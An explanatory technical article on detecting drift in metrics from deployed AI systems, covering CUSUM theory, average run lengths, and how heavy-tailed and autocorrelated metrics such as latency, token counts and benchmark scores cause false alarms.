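# Drift detection in monitored AI systems when metrics are heavy-tailed and autocorrelated

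## The monitoring problem and the CUSUM method

Drift detection is the task of deciding, as measurements arrive, whether the process that produces them has changed. The field grew out of factory quality control. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) dates the field's beginnings to the 1920s and 1930s, the years of Walter Shewhart's control charts. It places the first optimal and nearly optimal methods in the 1950s to 1970s, after Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the analyst decides after each observation whether to stop or continue. The same methods apply to metrics from an AI system in use, such as benchmark scores, error rates, response times and refusal rates.

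A public dashboard called *Did They Nerf Claude?* is a simple example of the monitoring problem. Twice a day it runs Anthropic's Claude models on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of expert-level science questions, because providers sometimes ship a change that makes a model worse. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a similar project, which grades Anthropic's coding tool every day on a curated subset of software engineering tasks. Scores like these vary even when the model doesn't change. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 50 questions right, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so a single reading of 72% is weak evidence that the model has gotten worse. Several such readings in a row are stronger evidence, and the operator needs a rule for how many low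 readings, and how low, should trigger an alarm.

A stream is the sequence of measurements of a metric. Drift is a lasting change in the process that produces the metric, as opposed to ordinary fluctuation, and the change point is the unknown time when the drift begins. An alarm before the change point is a false alarm. If the alarm comes after the change point, the detection delay is the number of observations between them.

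Two quantities describe how often a detector raises false alarms. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The false alarm probability is the chance of at least one false alarm over a stated monitoring period. A false alarm can come early even when the ARL is long, because run lengths vary widely around their mean, as shown in simulations by SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software. With one reading a day and an ARL of 465 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days is roughly one in five. Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process*, derive thresholds that cap this probability directly for a period of fixed length.

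All of this concerns online detection, which requires a decision as each observation arrives, whereas retrospective analysis locates changes in a complete record. An analyst reviewing a year of scores can use the months after a suspected change to confirm it, but an online detector has only past observations, and waiting for more increases the detection delay. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the tradeoff between delay and false alarms with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, their detector caught the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have made detection faster, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

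### Deriving CUSUM

Suppose that observations follow a probability density f0 before the change and f1 after it. The log-likelihood ratio of a single observation x is

ℓ(x) = log( f1(x) / f0(x) ).

The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is positive when x is more likely under the drifted process than under the old one, and negative when it is less likely. Its average is below zero before the change and above zero afterwards, so any kind of drift changes the sign of the average. *Change Detection Algorithms* (Basseville and Nikiforov, 1993) bases its account of the subject on this property.

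Now add up the ratios as they arrive. The running total slides downwards while nothing is wrong and climbs once the drift sets in, which puts its lowest point near the change point. The height of the total above its lowest value so far therefore measures the evidence for a drift. This height is the CUSUM statistic (for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. An equivalent description starts from hypotheses: for every possible change point s, compare "the drift began just after s" with "no drift", and keep the best-supported one,

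W_t = max over s from 0 to t of [ ℓ(x_(s+1)) + … + ℓ(x_t) ],

where the empty sum at s = t counts as zero. A computer does not have to search through all the values of s. Each new observation adds the same amount to every candidate, so the best candidate stays the best until its total falls below zero, at which point "no drift yet" fits the data better and the count starts afresh:

W_t = max(0, W_(t-1) + ℓ(x_t)), with W_0 = 0.

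Baron and Malov point out that the same recursion describes an inventory, which grows with supply and shrinks with demand but cannot fall below zero.

For a shift in the mean of normal data the formula becomes very simple. Standardise each measurement by subtracting the baseline mean and dividing by the baseline standard deviation, and call the result x_t. If the drift raises the mean by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio works out as δ(x_t − δ/2). Dividing through by the constant δ gives the form in everyday use:

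S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t − k), with an alarm as soon as S_t reaches h.

The allowance k equals δ/2, halfway between the old mean and the new. Without drift, the total falls by k per observation on average, and any drift larger than k makes it climb. The threshold h sets how much accumulated excess triggers an alarm. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that a CUSUM with a small k suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, and gives k = 0.5, aimed at a shift of one standard deviation, as the common default. This version detects only increases. To detect decreases as well, the operator runs a second CUSUM on −x_t, making the detector two-sided.

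### Ten days by hand

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks a day and fails 20 on average. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, the daily number of failures has a standard deviation of 4, so x_t is the number of failures on day t minus 20, divided by 4. Let k = 0.5 and h = 4, and suppose the model gets worse after day 4 and then fails 24 tasks a day on average.

| Day | Failures | x_t | x_t − k | S_t |
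|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 17 | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 27 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 26 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 26 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.25 |

The bad reading on day 2 raises the total a little, and two ordinary days bring it back to zero. From day 5 the total stays above zero. It passes 4 on day 10, the sixth day of the drift, although no single day was two standard deviations from normal. The last zero, on day 4, also estimates the change point, correctly in this example. With h = 5 there would be no alarm yet.

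### What the standard settings deliver

The figures below show these trade-offs for k = 0.5 and independent normal data. They come from SAS Institute (1999), *XCHART Statement*. The delay is the average for a one-standard-deviation shift that is present from the first observation.

| h | ARL, one-sided | ARL, two-sided | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335.37 | 167.68 | 8.38 |
| 5 | 930.89 | 465.44 | 10.38 |
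| 6 | 2,553.11 | 1,276.55 | 12.37 |

SigmaXL's figures for h = 5 agree, at 465.44 and 10.38. Monitoring both directions doubles the false alarm rate and so halves the ARL. Software normally computes the one-sided ARLs by solving an integral equation, then derives the two-sided ARLs from them. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) credits the integral equation method to Goel and Wu (1971).

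For the model with 100 daily tasks, a one-sided detector with h = 5 would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years and would detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% after about ten days. In the SAS table, the average delay rises to 38 observations for a shift of half a standard deviation, here a fall to 78%, and drops to 4 observations for a shift of two standard deviations. Retuning to k = 0.25 and h = 8 cuts the delay for the smaller shift from 38 to just under 29 observations, but it also lowers the one-sided ARL from 931 to 737.

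### Why CUSUM is the benchmark

Ranking detectors by delay is awkward, because the delay depends on when the drift begins and on what the data looked like just before. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that, among detectors with a given ARL, none has the shortest expected delay for every change point at once. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, settled on the worst case. For a detector that alarms at time T, with ν the last observation before the drift, his criterion is

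the largest value, over all ν and all possible histories x_1, …, x_ν, of E_ν[ max(0, T − ν) | x_1, …, x_ν ],

where E_ν is the expectation when the change occurs at ν. It is the average delay "guaranteed regardless of the behaviour" of the earlier observations, in the wording of *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012). For CUSUM the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero when the drift begins, since anything higher is a head start. The delays in the table above assume just that starting position, so they are Lorden's worst case already.

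Lorden proved that, as the required ARL grows, the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches

log(ARL) / D(f1‖f0),

and that CUSUM attains it. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation once the drift is in force, or in plainer terms the amount of evidence that each new observation contributes on average. For a normal mean that moves by δ standard deviations it equals δ²/2.

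To derive CUSUM's detection delay, suppose a new test starts at every observation, adds up log-likelihood ratios from there, and alarms when its sum reaches a level a. If nothing has changed, each test's likelihood ratio has probability at most e^(−a) of ever reaching e^a, the point at which the test alarms. Lorden showed that the earliest alarm among all the tests, which is the CUSUM alarm, then takes at least e^a observations on average. Setting a = log(ARL) therefore secures the required run length. After a change, the sum climbs by D per observation, so CUSUM takes about log(ARL)/D observations to detect it. The harder half of the proof shows that no other detector can do better in the limit.

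Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is optimal at any ARL, not only as the ARL goes to infinity. When its threshold is set to give exactly a chosen ARL, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of all detectors with at least that ARL.

The formula overestimates the delay in the published table but predicts its growth well. With δ = 1 the divergence is 0.5, and an ARL of 931 gives a benchmark delay of 13.7 observations, compared with the true 10.4. Moving h from 5 to 6 multiplies the ARL by 2.74, for which the formula predicts 2.0 extra observations of delay, and the table shows 1.99. Lorden's bound on false alarms is looser still, since it guarantees only an ARL of at least e^5, or 148, when the actual value is 931. Operators therefore take h from tables or simulation and use the logarithmic formula for planning. Under the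 formula, making false alarms rarer adds little delay, but small drifts take much longer to detect because halving the shift cuts the divergence to a quarter. A smaller test also increases the delay. With 50 tasks a day instead of 100, the same four-point fall in accuracy is only 0.71 standard deviations, so the divergence halves and the benchmark delay in days doubles.

Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it judges a detector by the worst possible history. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed averaging over histories in which no alarm has yet occurred and taking the worst case only over the change point. Xie and colleagues explain that CUSUM is also optimal in the limit under this criterion, but no counterpart to Moustakides's exact result was available when *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reviewed the field.

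### Alternatives to CUSUM

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest observation (or batch) and alarms when it is too far from the baseline, usually by three standard deviations. It catches big jumps quickly but is poor at detecting small shifts. In JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, the Shewhart chart has an in-control ARL of 370 and needs about 44 observations to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, while CUSUM has an in-control ARL of 465 and needs 10.4. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks z_t = (1 − λ)z_(t-1) + λx_t, where λ sets how quickly older observations lose weight, and alarms when z_t is too far from the baseline. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. Its recursion is R_t = (1 + R_(t-1)) · f1(x_t)/f0(x_t). According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, a 2009 comparison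 found that CUSUM detects changes faster when they come early in the stream and Shiryaev–Roberts when they come late.

### What the guarantees assume

The results of Lorden and Moustakides hold for independent observations that follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Measurements from AI systems often do not meet these conditions.

A wrong guess at f1 makes the detector slower than it could be, but the bound on false alarms still holds because the argument behind it works for any density in place of f1. The bound no longer holds if f0 is wrong. In the SAS table, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the one-sided ARL falls from 931 to 142 when the true mean is just a quarter of a standard deviation above the assumed baseline, which in the example with 100 daily tasks means 21 failures a day instead of 20.

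## Why AI metrics are heavy-tailed and autocorrelated, and how a standard monitor then fails

There is little official guidance on monitoring AI metrics that are neither independent nor normally distributed. Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed AI monitoring practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Accuracy and judge scores fit under functionality, which covers whether the system still works as intended, while latency fits under operations.

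The survey lists several prerequisites for drift monitoring that are missing. Practitioners have no agreed way to set performance baselines or choose the deviation that should trigger a review. Correct answers for live traffic often arrive late or never, and logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure. Rao and colleagues name drift detection as a barrier, and one of their open questions is how statistics must change when a system moves from development to production. They do not recommend a drift test or a way to calculate its false alarm rate.

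### Which metrics have heavy tails

| Metric | Possible values | Usual shape |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 per task, 0–100% per batch | Near normal for large batches |
| Judge score | A fixed scale, such as 1 to 10 | Bounded, often skewed |
| Refusals | 0 or 1 per request | Skewed when refusals are rare |
| Latency | Any positive time up to a timeout | Strongly skewed |
| Tokens | Any count up to a limit | Skewed or heavy-tailed |
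| Cost | Tokens times price | As for tokens |
| Tool calls | Any count up to a step limit | Skewed, possibly heavy-tailed |

Accuracy, judge scores (grades that another model assigns) and refusals need not be normally distributed, even though they have fixed limits. Suppose a model receives 100 requests a day and has a 1% chance of refusing each one. It will average one refusal a day, with a standard deviation of about one. Five or more refusals, which is at least four standard deviations above the mean, will occur on about one day in 290, compared with one in 30,000 under a normal distribution. Faults can also push a bounded metric far outside its usual range. In the earlier example of a 50-question test with an average score of 80%, if the script records an outage as 50 wrong answers, the score will be 14 standard deviations below the mean.

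The number of tokens per request, the word fragments that language models read and write, varies much more. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to a model-hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Prompts ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, with a heavy tail of very long ones. Latency ranged from under a second to tens of seconds, and the median time to complete a request rose in proportion to the length of the output. Such a wide range shows strong skew but doesn't prove that the tail follows a power law.

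In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted distributions to traffic from 3.54 billion requests on Alibaba's cloud. For general-purpose models, prompt lengths fitted a mixture of a Pareto distribution, whose tail is a power law, and a log-normal distribution, whose tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law. Output lengths mostly fitted an exponential distribution, which is skewed but not heavy-tailed. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had longer and more variable outputs.

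A single prompt can produce replies of very different lengths. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a public set of chats. On average, the 99th-percentile reply was 10.8 times as long as the median, and the longest tenth of replies held 36% of all tokens. An exponential distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for only 11% of the prompts, while the heavier-tailed log-t distribution passed for 93%.

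The paper also explains how a power law can arise. Suppose a reply ends at each token with probability p, and p differs between replies. A model writing structured data, for instance, is very unlikely to stop before the closing bracket. A reply with a given p is longer than n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). If the density of p near zero is cp^(α−1), for some positive constants c and α, then averaging over replies gives

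P(length > n) ≈ ∫ c p^(α−1) e^(−np) dp = cΓ(α) / n^α,

where Γ(α) is a constant. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. So a mixture of light-tailed replies can be heavy-tailed if enough of them have a very low chance of stopping. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's tool calls, if some tasks leave the agent with almost no chance of finishing at each step.

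The exponential fit in Xiang and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because they pooled production traffic while the scheduling paper sampled the same prompts repeatedly. A sample of 100 replies per prompt also provides little information about events with a probability of one in 10,000, which matter most for false alarms. Every deployment also has a token limit, which cuts off the tail, but the limit may be too high to help. For replies with a mean length of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 440, a limit of 32,000 tokens is about 72 standard deviations above the mean.

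Quantities computed from token probabilities can have heavy tails too. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) reports tail indices of 1.5 to 2.3 for log ratios of token probabilities. An index below 2 implies infinite variance, so dividing by a standard deviation would make no sense. However, the paper also reports that sub-gamma distributions, which have much lighter tails, fit most of the same data well, and the two descriptions can't both be right about the far tail.

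### Where autocorrelation comes from

Daily cycles are the most visible source of autocorrelation. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic peaked in the afternoon and evening (UTC) and fell overnight and at weekends throughout the year. If an hourly metric follows a daily sine wave with an amplitude of one standard deviation, each peak adds about 2.6 to a CUSUM total with k = 0.5. With a threshold of 5, that is about half the total needed to trigger a false alarm, even without noise.

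Cycles differ between platforms, though. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in the volume of 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace with customers around the world, but it did find one in burstiness, the unevenness of arrivals within five-minute windows. A correction for the time of day therefore has to be estimated from the metric's own history.

Changes in who is using the system also persist. For one of the models Xiang and colleagues studied, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Each large client's prompts and outputs stayed fairly stable, but the clients were busy at different times. Across the models, average prompt length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day, and average output length by a factor of up to 1.46. When a large client starts a job, the average over all requests shifts and stays shifted until the job ends, even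 though the model hasn't changed.

Requests also share hardware, which makes their latencies dependent. Nixon and colleagues found that busy periods tended to follow busy periods for many models. On overloaded servers, the 90th percentile of time to first token rose sharply. Caching adds to this dependence because the server can skip the part of a prompt it has already processed when a user returns soon after an earlier request. A run of returning users therefore produces a run of fast responses.

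Benchmark scores can be autocorrelated because they come from the same prompts. Suppose a monitor draws 50 new questions every Monday and runs them daily for a week. The model always answers half the questions in the pool correctly, and it gets each of the others right 60% of the time. Some weeks will have more hard questions than others, so scores throughout those weeks will tend to be lower. Differences between the weekly sets account for a quarter of the variance of a daily score, which gives scores from the same week a correlation of 0.25. Using the same questions every week would remove this source of autocorrelation, since their difficulty would be part of the baseline.

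In conversations, earlier outputs become part of later prompts, so an error can affect several later turns. For this reason, Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for treating a deployed model as a dependent process. Retrieved documents, tool results and user feedback create the same kind of dependence. Many distribution-free methods assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely, and this dependence violates that assumption.

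The slowest changes take months. In the trace from Nixon and colleagues, the median output length fell from a few hundred tokens to under 100 within the year. Users who joined later typically sent longer prompts. A baseline from the first month would have been badly out of date by the end of the trace.

### Measuring autocorrelation

The autocorrelation function gives the correlation between readings j steps apart, for each lag j. For n readings with mean x̄, its estimate is

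r_j = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+j) − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²,

where the upper sum runs over the n − j available pairs. If the readings are independent, about 95% of the estimates fall within 2/√n of zero. With 100 daily readings the band is ±0.2, so a true autocorrelation of 0.15 will often go unnoticed. Peaks at 24 hours or seven days indicate cycles.

What matters for a detector that adds up readings is the combined effect of all lags. The simplest useful case is the AR(1) model, in which each reading depends on the one before it plus fresh noise:

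x_t = r·x_(t−1) + e_t.

Scale the stream so that each reading has variance 1. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, gives the standard result that the covariance between readings j steps apart is then r^j. The variance of a sum of n readings contains n variances and, for each lag j, 2(n − j) covariances. Dividing by n and letting n grow gives the long-run variance,

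v = 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = 1 + 2r/(1 − r) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

The value of v is 3 when r = 0.5 and 9 when r = 0.8. Dividing the number of readings by v gives the effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would estimate the mean equally well. A baseline of 90 daily readings has an effective sample size of only 30 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.8.

A short effective baseline makes the estimated mean less accurate, and an underestimate causes more false alarms. As the SAS figures showed, underestimating the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation makes false alarms more than six times as frequent. The chance of an underestimate at least that large is about 1% with 90 independent readings, but about 20% with 90 autocorrelated readings at r = 0.8.

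The lag-1 correlation alone can give a poor estimate of the long-run variance. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) considers an AR(1) process with independent noise added to each reading. This model suits many AI metrics, which combine a slowly changing level with sampling noise from a limited number of tasks. If the slowly changing level accounts for 20% of the variance and has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, the metric's lag-1 correlation is only 0.19. A plain AR(1) model would then give v = 1.5, but the true value is 8.6 because the small correlations last for dozens of readings.

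### Measuring the tail

The Hill estimator measures the tail index α from the largest values in a sample. If the tail follows a power law, the logarithm of a large value's ratio to a high threshold has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. So sort the positive readings from largest to smallest, X_(1), X_(2), and so on, choose a number m of top values, and average:

1/α̂ = (1/m) Σ log( X_(i) / X_(m+1) ), for i from 1 to m.

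For independent readings, the standard error is about α/√m, or 0.3 when α = 3 and m = 100. A small m gives a noisy estimate and a large one includes ordinary values that don't follow the power law, so analysts plot the estimate against m and look for a range where it stays level. Autocorrelation makes the estimate noisier because extreme values then arrive in clusters, and m clustered values contain less information than m independent ones.

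Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such estimates go wrong. Zhou scored the outputs of four open-weight models with a toxicity classifier and used a related method to estimate a shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. The scores can't exceed 1, so their mean must be finite, yet the raw scores gave ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, which would imply tails so heavy that the mean is infinite or barely finite. The apparent heavy tail came from fitting an unbounded distribution to bounded scores. After Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

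Small samples produced a different error. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 values above its threshold, and a goodness-of-fit test did not detect the problem. Zhou also requires the estimate to stay within 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points in either direction. An operator with a few months of daily readings has far too little data to estimate the tail index reliably or run these checks, and should treat the index as unknown.

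### What counts as drift when readings depend on each other

Drift is a change in the distribution of a reading when readings are independent. When they are dependent, either of two distributions can change without the other: the marginal distribution, which describes a reading on its own, and the conditional distribution, which describes a reading given the earlier ones.

In an AR(1) stream with mean 0 and variance 1, r can jump from 0 to 0.8 without changing the marginal distribution if the noise shrinks to keep the variance at 1. A histogram of readings would eventually look the same, but the process has changed, and bad readings now come in long runs. The reverse can happen when a queue drains after an outage. Latency falls from hour to hour, so its marginal distribution changes, but the rule linking each hour to the last may stay the same. Xie suggests that a change in the conditional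 distribution may be the more relevant definition of drift for language model interactions.

A stable marginal distribution doesn't guarantee that a particular stream stays level. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives a counterexample. A stream starts at −1 or +1 with equal probability, then switches to the other value once, at a random time. At any fixed time, the two values are equally likely, so the marginal distribution never changes, but every stream contains a jump. Averaging over many streams hides these jumps, but an operator has only one stream to monitor.

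Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, argues that drift itself implies dependence. If the change point is unknown, earlier readings carry information about whether the change has happened, and so about the next reading. This is consistent with the standard CUSUM model, where readings are independent given the change point. But it means that drift can be mistaken for ordinary autocorrelation. If the mean of an independent stream shifts by one standard deviation halfway through a baseline, the estimated autocorrelation will be about 0.2 at every short lag. An operator who makes this mistake will treat the drift as part of the stream's normal behavior.

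The data alone are not enough to determine which slow movements are ordinary. If the questions change every week, someone watching the model will regard the resulting movement as ordinary fluctuation, but a monitor with only one week of data will treat it as a lasting shift. The operator has to decide which sources of variation belong to the baseline, and the baseline period has to be long enough to include them.

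### How autocorrelation causes false alarms

CUSUM adds up readings, so positive autocorrelation makes its total swing further than it would with independent readings. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows roughly how much this matters. For a one-sided CUSUM on a stream with long-run variance v, let

a = 2k(h + 1.166)/v. Then ARL ≈ v(e^a − a − 1)/(2k²).

The total moves in steps, so it usually passes the threshold instead of landing exactly on it, and the constant 1.166 corrects for this. Siegmund derived the formula for independent readings, where v = 1. Using the long-run variance of an autocorrelated stream instead is a further approximation.

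With k = 0.5, h = 5 and independent readings, a = 6.17 and the formula gives an ARL of 938, close to the exact 931. At r = 0.5, v rises to 3, a falls to 2.06 and the ARL drops to 29. With daily readings, an operator who expects one false alarm every two and a half years would get one a month.

That figure is probably too low, because the full long-run variance takes time to build up. At r = 0.5, the variance of a sum of five readings is only 2.2 times what it would be for independent readings, and CUSUM can cross a threshold of 5 in about five readings. Recalculating Siegmund's step correction for an AR(1) stream with r = 0.5 raises the constant from 1.166 to roughly 4.2 and the ARL to around 100. The uncorrected monitor would then give a false alarm about every three months, still nine times as often as intended. At r = 0.8, the simple formula gives an ARL of 5, which is too low to be credible.

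Precise values require simulation or numerical solution. In 1974, Johnson and Bagshaw studied how serial correlation affects CUSUM, and Byrd's *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures* (1980) tested their run-length approximations by simulation. For AR(1) streams with added noise, the 1997 paper on EWMA and CUSUM charts calculates run lengths from integral equations and Markov chains.

Raising the threshold can restore the original ARL, but it slows detection. At r = 0.5, an ARL of 938 requires an h of about 11 with the recalculated constant, or 14 with the original one. Either way, the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 10 readings to about 25. Another possible fix is whitening, which subtracts the predictable part of each reading.

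Autocorrelation has the opposite effect on a Shewhart chart, which tests each reading separately. Wieringa calculated that a chart with limits at three standard deviations of the readings has a longer ARL when the stream is autocorrelated. The same proportion of readings falls outside the limits, but those readings come in clusters with longer gaps between them. A CUSUM adds readings together, which makes it good at finding small shifts but also causes false alarms when the readings are correlated.

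### How heavy tails cause false alarms

With normal data, a false alarm takes a run of moderately high readings. With a heavy tail, one reading can be enough. Since the CUSUM total is never below zero, any reading of at least h + k raises an alarm immediately. The first alarm therefore comes no later than the first such reading, which gives

ARL ≤ 1 / P(X ≥ h + k).

This bound holds for any distribution of independent readings. It is useless for normal data, because accumulated readings almost always trigger the alarm much sooner. For power-law tails, it becomes nearly exact as h grows, because the total is usually near zero and a single huge jump is far more likely to trigger the alarm than a long climb. With such tails, the ARL is roughly 1/P(X > h) when h is much larger than k.

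The table gives this upper bound on the ARL for three distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, when k = 0.5. The cubic-tailed example is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which P(X > x) falls as 1/x³.

| Distribution | h = 5 | h = 10 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53 million | over 10^25 | far larger |
| Exponential | 665 | 98,700 | 2.2 billion |
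| Cubic tail | 815 | 5,510 | 40,700 |

At h = 5, the exponential distribution is slightly worse than the cubic one, so skewed metrics such as output length can break a standard monitor even without a power-law tail. The type of tail matters when the operator raises the threshold to get rid of the false alarms. Going from h = 5 to h = 10 multiplies the exponential bound by 148. For normal data, Siegmund's formula shows the ARL itself increasing by a factor of about 150. With a cubic tail, doubling a large threshold multiplies the ARL by only 2³, or 8. In the table, the factor is 6.8 at first and then 7.4, approaching 8 as k becomes small relative to h.

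With a cubic tail, an operator has to raise the threshold tenfold to make the ARL a thousand times longer. In general, the threshold grows in proportion to ARL^(1/α), where α is the tail index. Detection delay grows at the same rate, because after a change the total still climbs by a fixed average amount per reading. For normal data, an ARL of one million requires h of about 12, which gives an average delay of about 24 readings for a shift of one standard deviation. With the cubic tail, h has to be at least 59 and the delay is about 120 readings. Lorden's result that delay need only grow as the logarithm of the ARL no longer describes this detector.

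A token limit or timeout eventually stops this growth because no reading can exceed it. But if the limit is 72 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier example, the power law can hold at every threshold an operator would consider. Averaging helps only partly. If the mean of 100 independent requests with a cubic tail is standardised again, the chance of a very large jump is about 10 times lower than for a single request. It still falls only as the inverse cube of the threshold, because one enormous request can move the whole average.

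A CUSUM designed for normal data fails on heavy-tailed data because it weights each reading in proportion to its size. A reading 60 standard deviations above the baseline counts as overwhelming evidence of drift, even though it may be almost as likely without drift as with it.

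## Measuring and setting the false alarm rate

A threshold copied from a table for independent normal data can produce far more false alarms than intended. The operator can instead run the detector on null streams, which are real or simulated streams without drift, and set the threshold from the results. They first have to choose how to express the false alarm rate, then find null streams that resemble the metric.

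An alarm is hard to interpret without knowing the detector's false alarm rate. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. All five may be false if the detector gives a false alarm every 100 observations on average, but most are probably real if it gives one every 5,000.

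### Converting between criteria

The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of readings up to the first false alarm. If the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm, the ARL is also the average number of readings between false alarms, as *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) points out. Dividing the number of readings per day by the ARL therefore gives the average number of false alarms per day.

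The false alarm probability over N readings is P(T ≤ N). The local false alarm rate is the chance of a false alarm in the next few readings, given that none has occurred so far. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2019) studies capping this chance at every reading.

For a CUSUM on independent readings, these criteria are nearly interchangeable. The total keeps returning to zero, and each return is a fresh start with the same small chance of reaching the threshold. The waiting time for a rare event with a constant chance is roughly exponential, so

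P(T ≤ N) ≈ 1 − e^(−N/ARL),

and the local false alarm rate is about 1/ARL per reading. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that the approximation becomes exact for a class of detectors as the threshold grows. They conclude that the ARL is then a complete measure of false alarm risk.

The table applies the formula to a 30-day monitoring period.

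| Readings per day | False alarms per day if ARL = 1,000 | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days if ARL = 1,000 | ARL needed for a 5% chance in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 585 |
| 24 | 0.024 | 51% | 14,000 |
| 1,440 | 1.44 | over 99.9% | 842,000 |

An average run length (ARL) of 1,000 allows early alarms because an exponential waiting time has no minimum. The chance of a false alarm is 9.5% in the first 100 readings and 50% in the first 693. About 63% of first alarms come before reading 1,000, and a few very long runs raise the average.

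With a constant threshold, the first false alarm is also somewhat more likely to come early in the monitoring period than late. Kuhn and colleagues suggest varying the threshold over time to spread the risk evenly. The adjustment is small when the total risk is small. For a 5% chance of a false alarm over 100 readings, the permitted chance per reading rises from 0.050% to 0.053%.

The exponential formula can fail, and then it is only safe to convert from a false alarm probability to an ARL. Kuhn and colleagues show that a false alarm probability of at most α over N readings guarantees an ARL of at least N(1 − α). However, a long ARL does not limit the probability of a false alarm in a particular period. For example, a detector that alarms at the first reading half the time, and at reading 2,000 otherwise, has an ARL of about 1,000. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length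 Distribution* (2013) notes more generally that the ARL is only the mean of the run-length distribution and may not capture the whole risk.

When an ARL is too large to simulate, Chan and Lai (2013), in *Discussion on Change Points From Sequential Detection to Biology and Back*, recommend calculating it from a false alarm probability. For example, if simulations show a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 readings, the exponential formula gives an ARL of about one million.

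### Mei's critique of the ARL

An average over very different streams can hide frequent false alarms. Kuhn and colleagues cite examples that the statistician Yajun Mei published in 2008, in which a detector has a finite detection delay but an infinite ARL. Mei used mixture models for the data before the change, where chance selects one baseline distribution and all the readings before the change come from it.

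For example, suppose a company runs the same one-sided detector in many deployments with different baseline means, and false alarms are rarer where the mean is lower. The ARL is 2,000 readings in half of the deployments, 4,000 in a quarter, 8,000 in an eighth, and so on without limit. Each group adds 1,000 to the overall average, so the average is infinite, even though half of the deployments get a false alarm every 2,000 readings on average. The detection delay stays finite if drift moves every deployment to the same new distribution. Averaging the false alarm rates instead of the run lengths gives a more sensible result of one false alarm per 3,000 readings.

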